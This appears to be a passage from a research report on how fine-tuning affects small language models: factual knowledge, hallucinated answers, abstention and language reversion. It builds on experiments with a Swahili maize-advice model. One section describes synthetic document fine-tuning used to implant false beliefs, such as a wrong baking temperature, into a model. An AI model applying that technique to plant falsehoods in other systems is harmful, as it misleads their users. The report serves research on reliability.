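The fall in accuracy came from the Unknown facts, not from long training alone. When the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest, accuracy after 50 epochs was almost as high as at the early peak. Removing them made almost no difference at the early peak, because the model had hardly begun to learn them.

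The harm also spread to other subjects. On seven kinds of question absent from the training set, such as who founded a company, the equation had the same form but smaller coefficients, 3.2 for Known facts and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning the locations of unfamiliar towns thus made the model slightly worse at naming founders. This suggests that if the maize team teaches its model about local seed, the model's answers about lakes could change too, though the experiment tested only short factual questions.

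The effect is clearest in models trained on a single category.

| Training examples | Test accuracy at the early peak | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After training on Unknown facts, the model failed almost half of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best results, ahead of HighlyKnown ones. The choice of facts therefore affects the results even when the format stays the same, so Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

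Early stopping (ending training when held-out accuracy peaks) avoids most of the harm, but only because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts. It therefore does little for a team that wants the model to know about Tumaini 3. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8% throughout training, but by the end it answered only 55.6% of all the questions.

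All of these findings come from one model under full tuning. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, applied the SLiCK categories to two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, which they tuned with LoRA on MaybeKnown facts only. Even with this favourable training data, 21% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of Llama 3's fell to a lower category. About 3% of Qwen2's Unknown facts and 8% of Llama 3's rose to MaybeKnown or better, although neither model had trained on them. A retest of the untuned model showed that some of this movement is chance. Some "unknown" facts may also have already been in the model but hard to elicit. Li and colleagues left Unknown facts out of the first round of training, so their counts provide little evidence of how fast small models learn them.

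### Why new facts are hard to add

To study how models acquire facts, Zucchet and colleagues trained models of 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute can be inferred from the others, so the model can predict one correctly only if it has learned it or guesses.

Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each employer is. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to connect individuals with their attributes only after this plateau.

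During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where it predicts the attribute. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by giving a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau. The new model learned the facts without a plateau.

The same process produced false confidence. Before the model had learned about any individuals, it spread its predictions over all the possible attributes. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen.

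False confidence makes later learning harder, because fine-tuning has to undo it before the model can learn the correct fact. Suppose there are 200 equally common universities. A model that has no information about where a person studied gives the right university a probability of 1 in 200, for a log-loss penalty of 5.3. A model that strongly favours a wrong university might give the right one a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a penalty of 9.2.

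When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced how much the models had forgotten by the end, but did not prevent the early collapse.

The tiny models lost old facts faster than PaLM 2-S did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. With 128 examples per step, PaLM 2-S had taken roughly 240 to 480 steps by its early peak. At that point, even the version trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly. The larger model, its far broader pretraining or a lower learning rate could explain the difference. The tiny models are good evidence that new facts are hard to learn in fine-tuning, but they probably exaggerate how quickly old ones disappear.

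### Recall without use

Models often fail the reverse test even when they pass the first two. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 30 invented facts that gave a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The 175-billion-parameter version produced the name 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. Llama 7B's accuracy in reverse was also near zero. The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

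The likely reason is that next-token prediction never trains a model to produce the earlier part of a sentence from the later part. In the Tumaini 3 example, the name is always part of the question, which the loss usually excludes, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that ordinary training still gave near-zero reverse accuracy on Gemma 3 4B. Hiding words in the context and training the model to restore them raised accuracy to 45.0% on one set of invented celebrities, but accuracy fell back to zero if the hidden words never included the name. Internal measurements suggested that the model had stored the two directions as separate entries. The maize team can avoid the problem by adding the reverse question to its training set, though this requires another example for every fact.

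In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six small models 1,000 biomedical facts, most of them new to the models. They then asked questions that required combining two facts. For example, if one fact linked a tissue to a gene and another linked that gene to a drug, the question asked which drug targets a gene found in that tissue. After 50 epochs with LoRA, Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled 99.8% of the facts but answered only 7.8% of the two-step questions. Llama 3.1 8B did best on these questions, answering 18.2%.

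To test whether the model lacked the facts or had them but could not use them, Dai and colleagues copied its internal representation of the first entity from one layer to another while it answered the question. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score to 44.0%, compared with 15.0% when they copied a representation from an unrelated question. The 44.0% is an upper limit, because a question counted as solved if copying between any pair of layers gave the right answer. Even so, it indicates that much of the information was in the model, but not in the layers where it was needed for reasoning. Asking the models to write out their steps raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12.4% to 39.0%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 13.2%.

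A dataset closer in size to the maize team's gave similar results. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on documentation for a software library called Lamini, training a low-rank adapter for four epochs. The dataset had 1,260 question-answer pairs, including 140 for testing. GPT-4 judged about 82% of the test answers correct, counting those with extra detail, although the percentages correspond to 98 graded answers, not 140. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89.

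Porwal and colleagues then tested 39 function and parameter names, moving each to the next test only if it passed the previous one. Of these names, 23 made their purpose clear, such as "cancel_job", and the other 16 were less revealing, such as "improve".

| Test | Revealing names | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Name the function from a task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
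| Pick it from five similar names | 1 of 9 | None left |
| See its likeness to a familiar tool | 0 of 1 | None left |

The reported 0% retrieval for new entities with uncommon names is therefore based on three functions, and the 0% on advanced reasoning on one. Zero out of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. The earlier results are more informative. The model could describe only 3 of the 16 functions whose names revealed little about what they did, which suggests that it often relied on the name rather than the documentation. In the third test, the model got one answer out of nine right, while random guessing would have got about two. The second test required the model to produce a name from a description, so the reversal curse may have contributed to the failures. Porwal and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have been too small for real learning and that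 they tested only one size of model.

### Facts implanted through varied documents

Most of these experiments presented each fact in one or a few forms. Researchers have had more success changing what a model treats as true by presenting a fact in many different texts. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes articles, textbook pages and news items that presuppose the fact. Researchers then train the model under study on these texts as if they were more pretraining text.

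*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The experiments were mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the small models this report covers. The tuned model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven and accounted for its consequences when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It also usually held to plausible false claims when a second model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile.

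The standard recipe used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, or 20 million tokens. False beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports good recall after about one million tokens. It used two million tokens in 1,000 documents to teach one or two facts, and scores on open questions rose from typically 0% to over 80%.

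Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Plain paraphrases were enough for direct questions, but performance on harder, indirect questions improved greatly as the documents became more diverse. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) likewise attributes the diminishing returns from extra synthetic text to a lack of variety. When its mixed training method was combined with text that varied in both topic and style, accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

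Simple facts may need much less text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five rewordings sufficed during pretraining, though its own researchers preferred 200 to 300 short documents, or about 5,000 tokens, for each invented entity in each language. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) point out that manuals and technical documents seldom repeat a fact, which makes it hard to teach the model that fact through further training. As an easy substitute for paraphrases, they replace random words in the input while leaving the prediction targets unchanged.

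Question-answer data can also implant facts. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked as well as documents if the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words. Training only on the answers, the usual practice, worked less well.

When the fine-tuning data included no ordinary web text, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated text or using fewer documents reduced the model's internal bias towards the implanted subject, but also affected how well the model learned the fact.

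Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts. The evidence indicates that a set like the maize team's, with a few thousand pairs that each state a fact once, can teach a small model to repeat those facts if training runs long enough, but the model will often be unable to reverse them or reason with them. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training for that long also made other answers worse. The single pair about Tumaini 3 has about 100 tokens, while *Propensities Please* found a million sufficient for good recall. A team could use that much text for a few important facts, but 2,000 facts at the same rate would take 2 billion tokens.

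## Invented answers as a learned default

The training pair about Tumaini 3 can change the model even if the fact itself never becomes usable. Its answer is a short, confident sentence with a number in it, and the model can learn to write such sentences well before it connects the variety with 95 days. According to one account of hallucination, tuning teaches the model to meet every question with an answer of a certain form, so it writes an answer of that form even when it lacks the knowledge. The figure of 640 metres for Lake Tanganyika would then come from a habit learned from 2,000 examples, none of which had *sijui* ("I don't know") as the answer.

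### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues turned this idea into a precise prediction. For a familiar training question, the base model already links the question to its answer, so tuning can easily make that answer more probable. For an unfamiliar question, the link is missing. The model can still lower its loss by learning what kinds of answers unfamiliar questions tend to have, without using the questions themselves. Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

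P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

L is the loss, and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, which in instruction tuning is the desired answer. The formula does not include the question, so P_unf is the same for every unfamiliar question. The hypothesis is that the model learns P_unf during tuning and falls back on it when a user asks something unfamiliar.

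In instruction tuning, the blind guess equals the spread of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Suppose there are N such examples and the answer y occurs n_y times. The loss is

−Σ n_y log P(y)

and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which requires n_y/P(y) to be the same for every answer. It follows that P(y) = n_y/N.

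For example, a fine-tuning set might contain 100 question-answer pairs about maize varieties absent from the base model's training data, with 60 answers of "90 days" and 40 of "120 days". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.673, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.984. Without information about the individual varieties, a model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by matching the proportions of answers in the set.

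### Tests with letters and "I don't know"

Kang and colleagues tested the prediction by tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions answered with a single letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 0.70, and unfamiliar questions made up half of the training set. In one version of the set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In a skewed version, the familiar questions kept the even spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

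On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the evenly trained model drifted towards a quarter for each letter, while the model trained on the skewed set drifted towards half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D. A or D was still the answer to a quarter of the skewed set as a whole, so a model that had learned only the overall mix of letters would have kept giving A and D that share. This suggests that the unfamiliar examples in particular caused the drift.

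The researchers then tuned the same base model on three versions of TriviaQA, treating a question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

| Training set | Answers to familiar examples | Answers to unfamiliar examples | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answered | Correct answer | Correct answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Targeted abstention | Correct answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
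| Scattered abstention | Mostly or partly answered, some "I don't know" | The same mixture | No change in how often it abstained |

The targeted and scattered sets had the same share of "I don't know" labels, but on different questions, and only the targeted model learned to abstain on questions it could not answer correctly. The fully answered set is the closest to the maize team's. Every answer in it was true, yet the model trained on it invented answers, so checking the facts in the maize pairs would not remove this risk.

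Longer answers showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarise the premises of films and books. As the titles became more obscure, the summaries kept about the same amount of detail, but more of it was false. For *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the model invented a premise about a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy.

### When guessing pays

Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for whatever it produces instead of a desired answer to copy. The model could answer or abstain. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

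2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

If abstaining scores 0, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the probability of a correct answer, p, exceeds 0.6. If abstaining scores −3, guessing is never worse, and it is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random choice among four options has an expected reward of −1.75, which is worse than abstaining at 0 but better than abstaining at −3.

On unfamiliar questions, models penalised for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while models that received a reward of 0 for abstaining increasingly abstained. Before this stage, the researchers had tuned the models to abstain on 40% of TriviaQA questions or 50% of MMLU questions, so the rewards determined whether the models continued to abstain when unsure. The experiment does not show that rewards alone would produce abstention in a model never trained to abstain, such as the maize model.

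Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the probability p of being right is greater than t. Halving the rewards above gives +1 and −1.5, so t = 0.6. Ordinary accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so t is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

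The effect on rankings can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but scoring +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, with an average of −0.34 per question against −1.77. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the figures illustrate the scoring but are weak evidence about small models.

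Instruction tuning does not score answers, so scoring affects a narrowly tuned model only through people's decisions. If the maize team saves several versions of its model and keeps the one with the most correct answers, it will favour versions that guess. Developers who filter refusals out of their training data, as Liquid AI did for LFM2, also encourage guessing.

### Errors before any tuning

A base model also has reasons to produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They turn the language model into a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a threshold probability, then test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, their bound is

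error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their actual frequency. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss.

The bound is strong for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, which puts |V|/|E| below 0.003. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, the judge is wrong half the time, and a calibrated model that names a date will be wrong more than 99% of the time. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts occur only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the text it was trained on.

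In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the research "entirely theoretical". Its bound holds for models of any size, but the theory counts a poor fit to the data as one source of error, so small models should make more mistakes on average. Even so, a small model may more easily recognise when it can't answer. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no Māori can simply decline, while a model with some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The maize model has a little Swahili, so it faces this harder task.

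### Training on another model's knowledge

Developers often tune small models on answers written by larger ones. According to the knowledge-mismatch hypothesis, this teaches the small model to guess, because the larger model's answers contain facts the small one lacks. Training the small model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly would instead teach it to withhold information.

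Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this on LLaMA 7B. They asked the base model TriviaQA questions and built a tuning set from the results, labelling each question with the correct answer if the model got it right and with "I don't know" if it didn't. They built a second set the same way from LLaMA 13B's answers, then tuned the 7B model on each set for one to five epochs. The figures below are averages over the five results, on 17,524 unseen questions.

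| Labels based on | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 7B model knew | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| What the 13B model knew | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers rose by 125% on average across the five comparisons, and Wee and Baghdadi took this to confirm the hypothesis. But the larger model had failed on fewer questions, so its set also contained fewer "I don't know" labels, and they think this is why the tuned model abstained less. On average, for every two fewer abstentions, there was about one more correct answer and one more wrong one. Some of the added errors may therefore have arisen because the tuned model saw fewer examples of abstention, regardless of the mismatch in knowledge.

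In a later experiment, reported in *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) held the number of refusals fixed. They tuned Qwen 3 4B on 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, a total close to the maize team's 2,000. They split each answer into separate claims and had another model write five questions about each factual claim. A claim counted as known if the base model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. They then varied only which claims they left in the ordinary answers, and asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

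| Known share of the factual claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported, when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same 302 refusals lost almost all their effect once the ordinary answers also went beyond the base model's knowledge. This fits the TriviaQA result, since refusals can teach a model where its knowledge ends only if the substantive answers stay within that knowledge. Making half the claims unknown did nearly as much harm as making all of them unknown. The number of claims per training answer also fell, from 16.5 to 12.6, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of unknown claims. The model trained only on known claims was also more cautious and so gave fewer correct facts in total. Even so, this is the most direct evidence for a learned default in a small model.

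### From maize to lakes

Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as the tuning examples to isolate the effect of missing knowledge. They tested a trivia model on unseen trivia, which is like asking the maize model about another unknown seed variety. They did not test anything like a question about a lake.

The result extends that far only if three conditions hold. The tuning set must contain unfamiliar examples, because without them the model would not learn to guess blindly. The manner of answering must carry over to new subjects, which is plausible given that Hewitt and colleagues' poetry model could follow requests for recipes. And the model must process an unknown lake depth and an unknown seed variety as similar cases, so that a default learned on one applies to the other. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, states that narrowly tuned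 models may try to answer beyond their domain when prompts differ from the training data, but it reports no experiment of its own to support this. Becker and colleagues came closer to testing such transfer by tuning on general conversations and testing on biographies, though a broad tuning set makes transfer easier.

If the default ignored the question entirely, the maize model might also give the wrong kind of answer, such as that Lake Tanganyika is 90 days deep. Its actual reply had the right unit and a believable depth, so the model must have used part of the question. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are partly familiar.

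Ghosh and colleagues suggest one possible source of the content in such cases. Four experts marked phrases in instruction-tuned models' answers that were false or did not help answer the question, so the study's "hallucinations" include true but irrelevant statements. About 72% of the marked phrases occurred word for word in the tuning data. Because a phrase can recur by chance, the experts then read the matching examples and found that the models tended to borrow from examples about similar concepts. When asked for the largest and shortest words in English, one model drew on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. When asked what causes the northern lights, another listed places to see them.

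With full tuning of Llama 2 7B, the experts traced 87% of 1,000 invented phrases to a related training example, compared with 13.9% of 500 with LoRA. The two methods used the same learning rate, which may again explain some of this gap. The links also rest on human judgement and are hard to verify, because the test questions that produced the errors and the training examples linked to them had an average similarity of only 0.418.

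A borrowed phrase depends more on the question's topic than P_unf does. If a maize answer mentioned a variety that grows at 640 metres above sea level, the model might give the same number when asked about a depth in metres. The team could search its 2,000 answers for "640" in a few seconds. If it had used LoRA and found nothing, pretraining would be the likelier source of the number.

Learning to write long answers can also lead a model to invent facts. Ghosh and colleagues found that models tuned on long answers often started with correct information and then made up details to fill the space. A model tuned on LIMA answers that GPT-4 had shortened was more factual, though its answers had less depth. The maize model's one-sentence style leaves less room for padding, but it still requires a figure when the user asks for one.

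### A sense of familiarity

For a default to apply only when knowledge is missing, the model must internally distinguish familiar from unfamiliar subjects. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found such a signal in three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded almost only to names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only to names it could not. The same features distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs, which supports the assumption that a model represents unfamiliarity in a similar way across subjects.

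The features came from the base models, but they also affected the versions tuned for chat. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused almost every question. When they strengthened the "known" feature, refusals fell slightly, and the model gave a date of birth for Wilson Brown, an invented athlete it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat tuning had connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, refusal. Google had included refusals in Gemma 2's tuning data to teach this behaviour. The maize set has none, so even if its base model contains the same signal, nothing in the tuning data teaches the model to connect it to *sijui*.

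In 2025, Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model whose size it has not published. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random. Without the chat format, it continued a sentence about him with "pickleball", which suggests that guessing was the original behaviour and that tuning added the refusal. The interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, and some failed, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

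One of Claude's natural errors resembles the lake answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, although the model lacked the fact. Lake Tanganyika is also well known, so a model could recognise the name without having learned the lake's depth. Recognition may carry over between languages when facts do not. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports entity features shared across languages in a model that confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. A Swahili question about a lake could fail in the same way if the base model can recall facts about it only in English, though this is an inference from a single small model.

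The maize model has no default refusal for familiarity to switch off, so the evidence from Kang and colleagues and from Becker and colleagues is more relevant to small, narrowly tuned models than the circuit in Claude. That evidence concerns only questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Tuning can also spoil answers that the base model used to get right, and a habit of guessing explains these errors less well. The harm from such a habit should not depend on what the names in the new facts look like, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that equally unknown facts did far more damage when their names resembled real ones.

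## When a model reverts to its dominant language

The maize model's answer about vaccines was true but in English, so invented facts can't explain the failure. This is language reversion, in which a model answers in its dominant language (the one with the largest share of its pretraining text) when the user expected another. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows another kind of language confusion, in which Llama 3.1 8B mixed Ukrainian words into its answer to a Korean prompt.

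Reversion can affect a whole answer, some of its lines or a single word. Marchisio and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of request. Usually the user writes in the target language and expects a reply in it, but sometimes the user writes in one language and asks for a reply in another, as in "Reply in Turkish". A model can handle one kind well and the other badly.

### Related terms

Bilingual people often change languages mid-sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A farmer who types *Nipe spacing ya mahindi* ("Give me the spacing for maize") is code-switching, and a reply containing the word "spacing" would suit that farmer. Reversion is defined by what the user expects, so the same English word can be an error in one conversation and natural in another.

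In machine translation, this problem is called off-target translation. A system asked to translate Swahili into Korean produces English instead, typically because it was trained mainly to translate to and from English and never on that language pair.

The term "source language hallucination" comes from research that tuned a multilingual model on a task in one language, the source, and then used it in others. The model often answered in the source language. *Empirical study of pretrained multilingual language models for zero-shot cross-lingual generation* (Chirkova, Liang and Nikoulina, 2023) lists two other names for this, catastrophic forgetting and accidental translation. "Hallucination" here refers to the language of the output, and the content may still be true.

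The source language is the language of the tuning examples, and the dominant language is the language of the pretraining text. Both were English in most experiments, so an English answer could be either source language hallucination or reversion to the dominant language. The maize model was tuned on Swahili, but its dominant language is English. Its English answer about vaccines is therefore reversion, and experiments with models tuned only on English do little to explain why it happened.

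A model tuned in one language can still answer in others. Chirkova and colleagues tuned several models of about 600 million parameters on English summarisation and question answering, then tested them in other languages. As the researchers raised the learning rate, the models first mixed languages and then answered in English. A lower rate almost eliminated wrong-language output without hurting task scores in the other languages.

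### Borrowed terms and weak Swahili

*Weka mbolea ya DAP wakati wa kupanda* ("Apply DAP fertiliser at planting") contains an English abbreviation, but farmers buy the fertiliser under that name. A sensible test is whether a competent writer of the target language would have chosen the term for this reader. "DAP" passes, but *Panda mahindi when the rains begin* fails because Swahili has ordinary words for the English part. Marchisio and colleagues similarly excluded capitalised words from their list of English errors, so that "AI" in a Japanese sentence would not count as confusion.

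A harder case is a model that writes Swahili so badly that English is the best it can do. Its English answer still counts as reversion, because the definition depends only on the output, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that can write a good Swahili answer only needs steering towards it, while one that can't needs more training in Swahili. To tell them apart, a tester can explicitly ask for Swahili, or supply the first few words of a Swahili answer, and judge the result.

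Chirkova and colleagues asked whether their models tuned at high learning rates were giving better answers, but in the wrong language. They translated those models' outputs into the target languages and compared them with the answers of models tuned at lower rates. On summaries, one model's translated outputs scored 4.0 on a measure of overlapping word pairs, against 7.7 for answers written directly in the target languages. They concluded that the wrong-language outputs were worse answers. However, the translation step makes this conclusion less certain. In two of their question-answering comparisons, the translated answers scored lower even though both sides had the same learning rate (46.2 against 58.6 in one case), so translation itself must have lowered the score.

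Models that recover easily are better evidence that weak ability is not always the cause. The same models wrote in the target language when tuned at a lower learning rate. Marchisio and colleagues found that five solved examples raised a base model's line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 99.0%, although none of the examples was in the target language, so the model could already write in these languages.

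### Instruction tuning centred on English

Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using prompts in the target language (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese or Chinese). All four models are far larger than the small models this report covers.

| Model | Line-level pass rate, base | Line-level pass rate, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
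| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R (35B) | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 78.4% | 99.2% |

A pass means only that the text is in the right language, so a base model can pass without answering the question. Even so, instruction tuning moved the two families in opposite directions, which suggests that the cause is the tuning data or method rather than instruction tuning itself. The damage to Llama 2 also varied by language. Its instruction-tuned version passed 95.7% of the time in Spanish, 59.0% in German and 0.3% in Arabic.

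Marchisio and colleagues tuned Command R Base themselves to test the effect of the data. The pass rates below are averages over 15 languages for prompts in the target language and over 14 for English prompts that asked for another language.

| Version of Command R Base | Prompt in the target language | English prompt naming another language |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| English-only instruction tuning | 77.8% | 78.3% |
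| English-only preference tuning added | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Instruction tuning on a mix that was 90% English | 98.3% | 78.2% |

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Tuning on English-only pairs made the model less likely to answer in the language of the prompt, but much better at answering in a language the prompt explicitly requested. Using other languages for one-tenth of the examples nearly eliminated the failure to match the prompt's language, so a high share of English in the tuning data is not harmful in itself.

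Marchisio and colleagues thought the English-only result likely explained Llama's scores. It probably explains part of them. But English-only tuning cut Command R Base's score by 8.4 points, while Llama 2 lost more than 90, so either Meta's recipe also differed in other ways or Llama was more susceptible. Llama 3.1 did not have the problem, with the 70B Instruct model passing 99.0% of the time across the 15 languages, compared with 46.0% for the Llama 3 version.

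*Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) reports that a model tuned only on English could follow Finnish instructions, but fewer than half of its responses were in Finnish.

### Small models tested in 2026

Choo and colleagues used Marchisio's prompts to test four small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The target languages were Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and an answer failed if it contained even one word in the wrong language. On prompts written in the target language, 96.1% of answers passed when English words were allowed and 83.5% when any English counted as an error. They consider the count that allows English closer to real use, because abbreviations, technical terms and section headings are often in English.

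Neither figure measures reversion, because the lenient count passes an answer written entirely in English and the strict count fails a good answer for one borrowed word. The share of individual words in the target language is more useful, and it was still 99.65% under the strict rule. If the answers were similar in length, at most about one in 300 can have been entirely in English.

The same models did much worse when an English prompt asked for another language. Only 43.9% of answers passed the strict test, and 78.1% of the words were in the target language, so long stretches of English must have been common.

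These four general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scores measure what a small model can do before fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

### The same questions in seven languages

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on Mintaka, a dataset with the same questions in several languages. The tuning data for each resulting model was in only one of seven languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. The models had to answer from memory, and the tuning data contained none of the knowledge the test required, so any correct answer came from pretraining.

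The researchers then asked questions in the six languages other than English. They kept only questions whose correct answer is different in English, as "Allemagne" differs from "Germany". Their measure, the CoCo-CoLa ratio ("correct concept, correct language"), is the share of correct answers given in the language of the question rather than English. The figures below are averages over the six languages.

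| Model | Untuned | Tuned in English | Tuned in the language of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 11% | 90% |

Model size made little difference. The untuned models already gave about half of their correct answers in English, and after English tuning the share rose to nearly nine in ten. The tuning language hardly affected accuracy when correct answers in either language were counted. The 1B model averaged 50% after English tuning and 52% after tuning in the language of the question, while the 8B model averaged 56% and 52%. A French speaker would have seen a model that failed most questions, although it was giving the right answers in English.

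Rahmati and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that controls the output language. They trained each English-tuned model further in a target language, updating only some of its layers. Training the last six of the 1B model's 16 layers raised its average ratio from 12% to 82%, while training the first ten raised it to 49%. In the 3B model, the ratio reached 85% when the later half was trained and 59% when the earlier half was. In the 8B model, the figures were 91% and 76%. The later layers have more influence, but the earlier ones clearly have some, especially in the largest model. Training only the later layers took half the time of full training and 65% of the memory.

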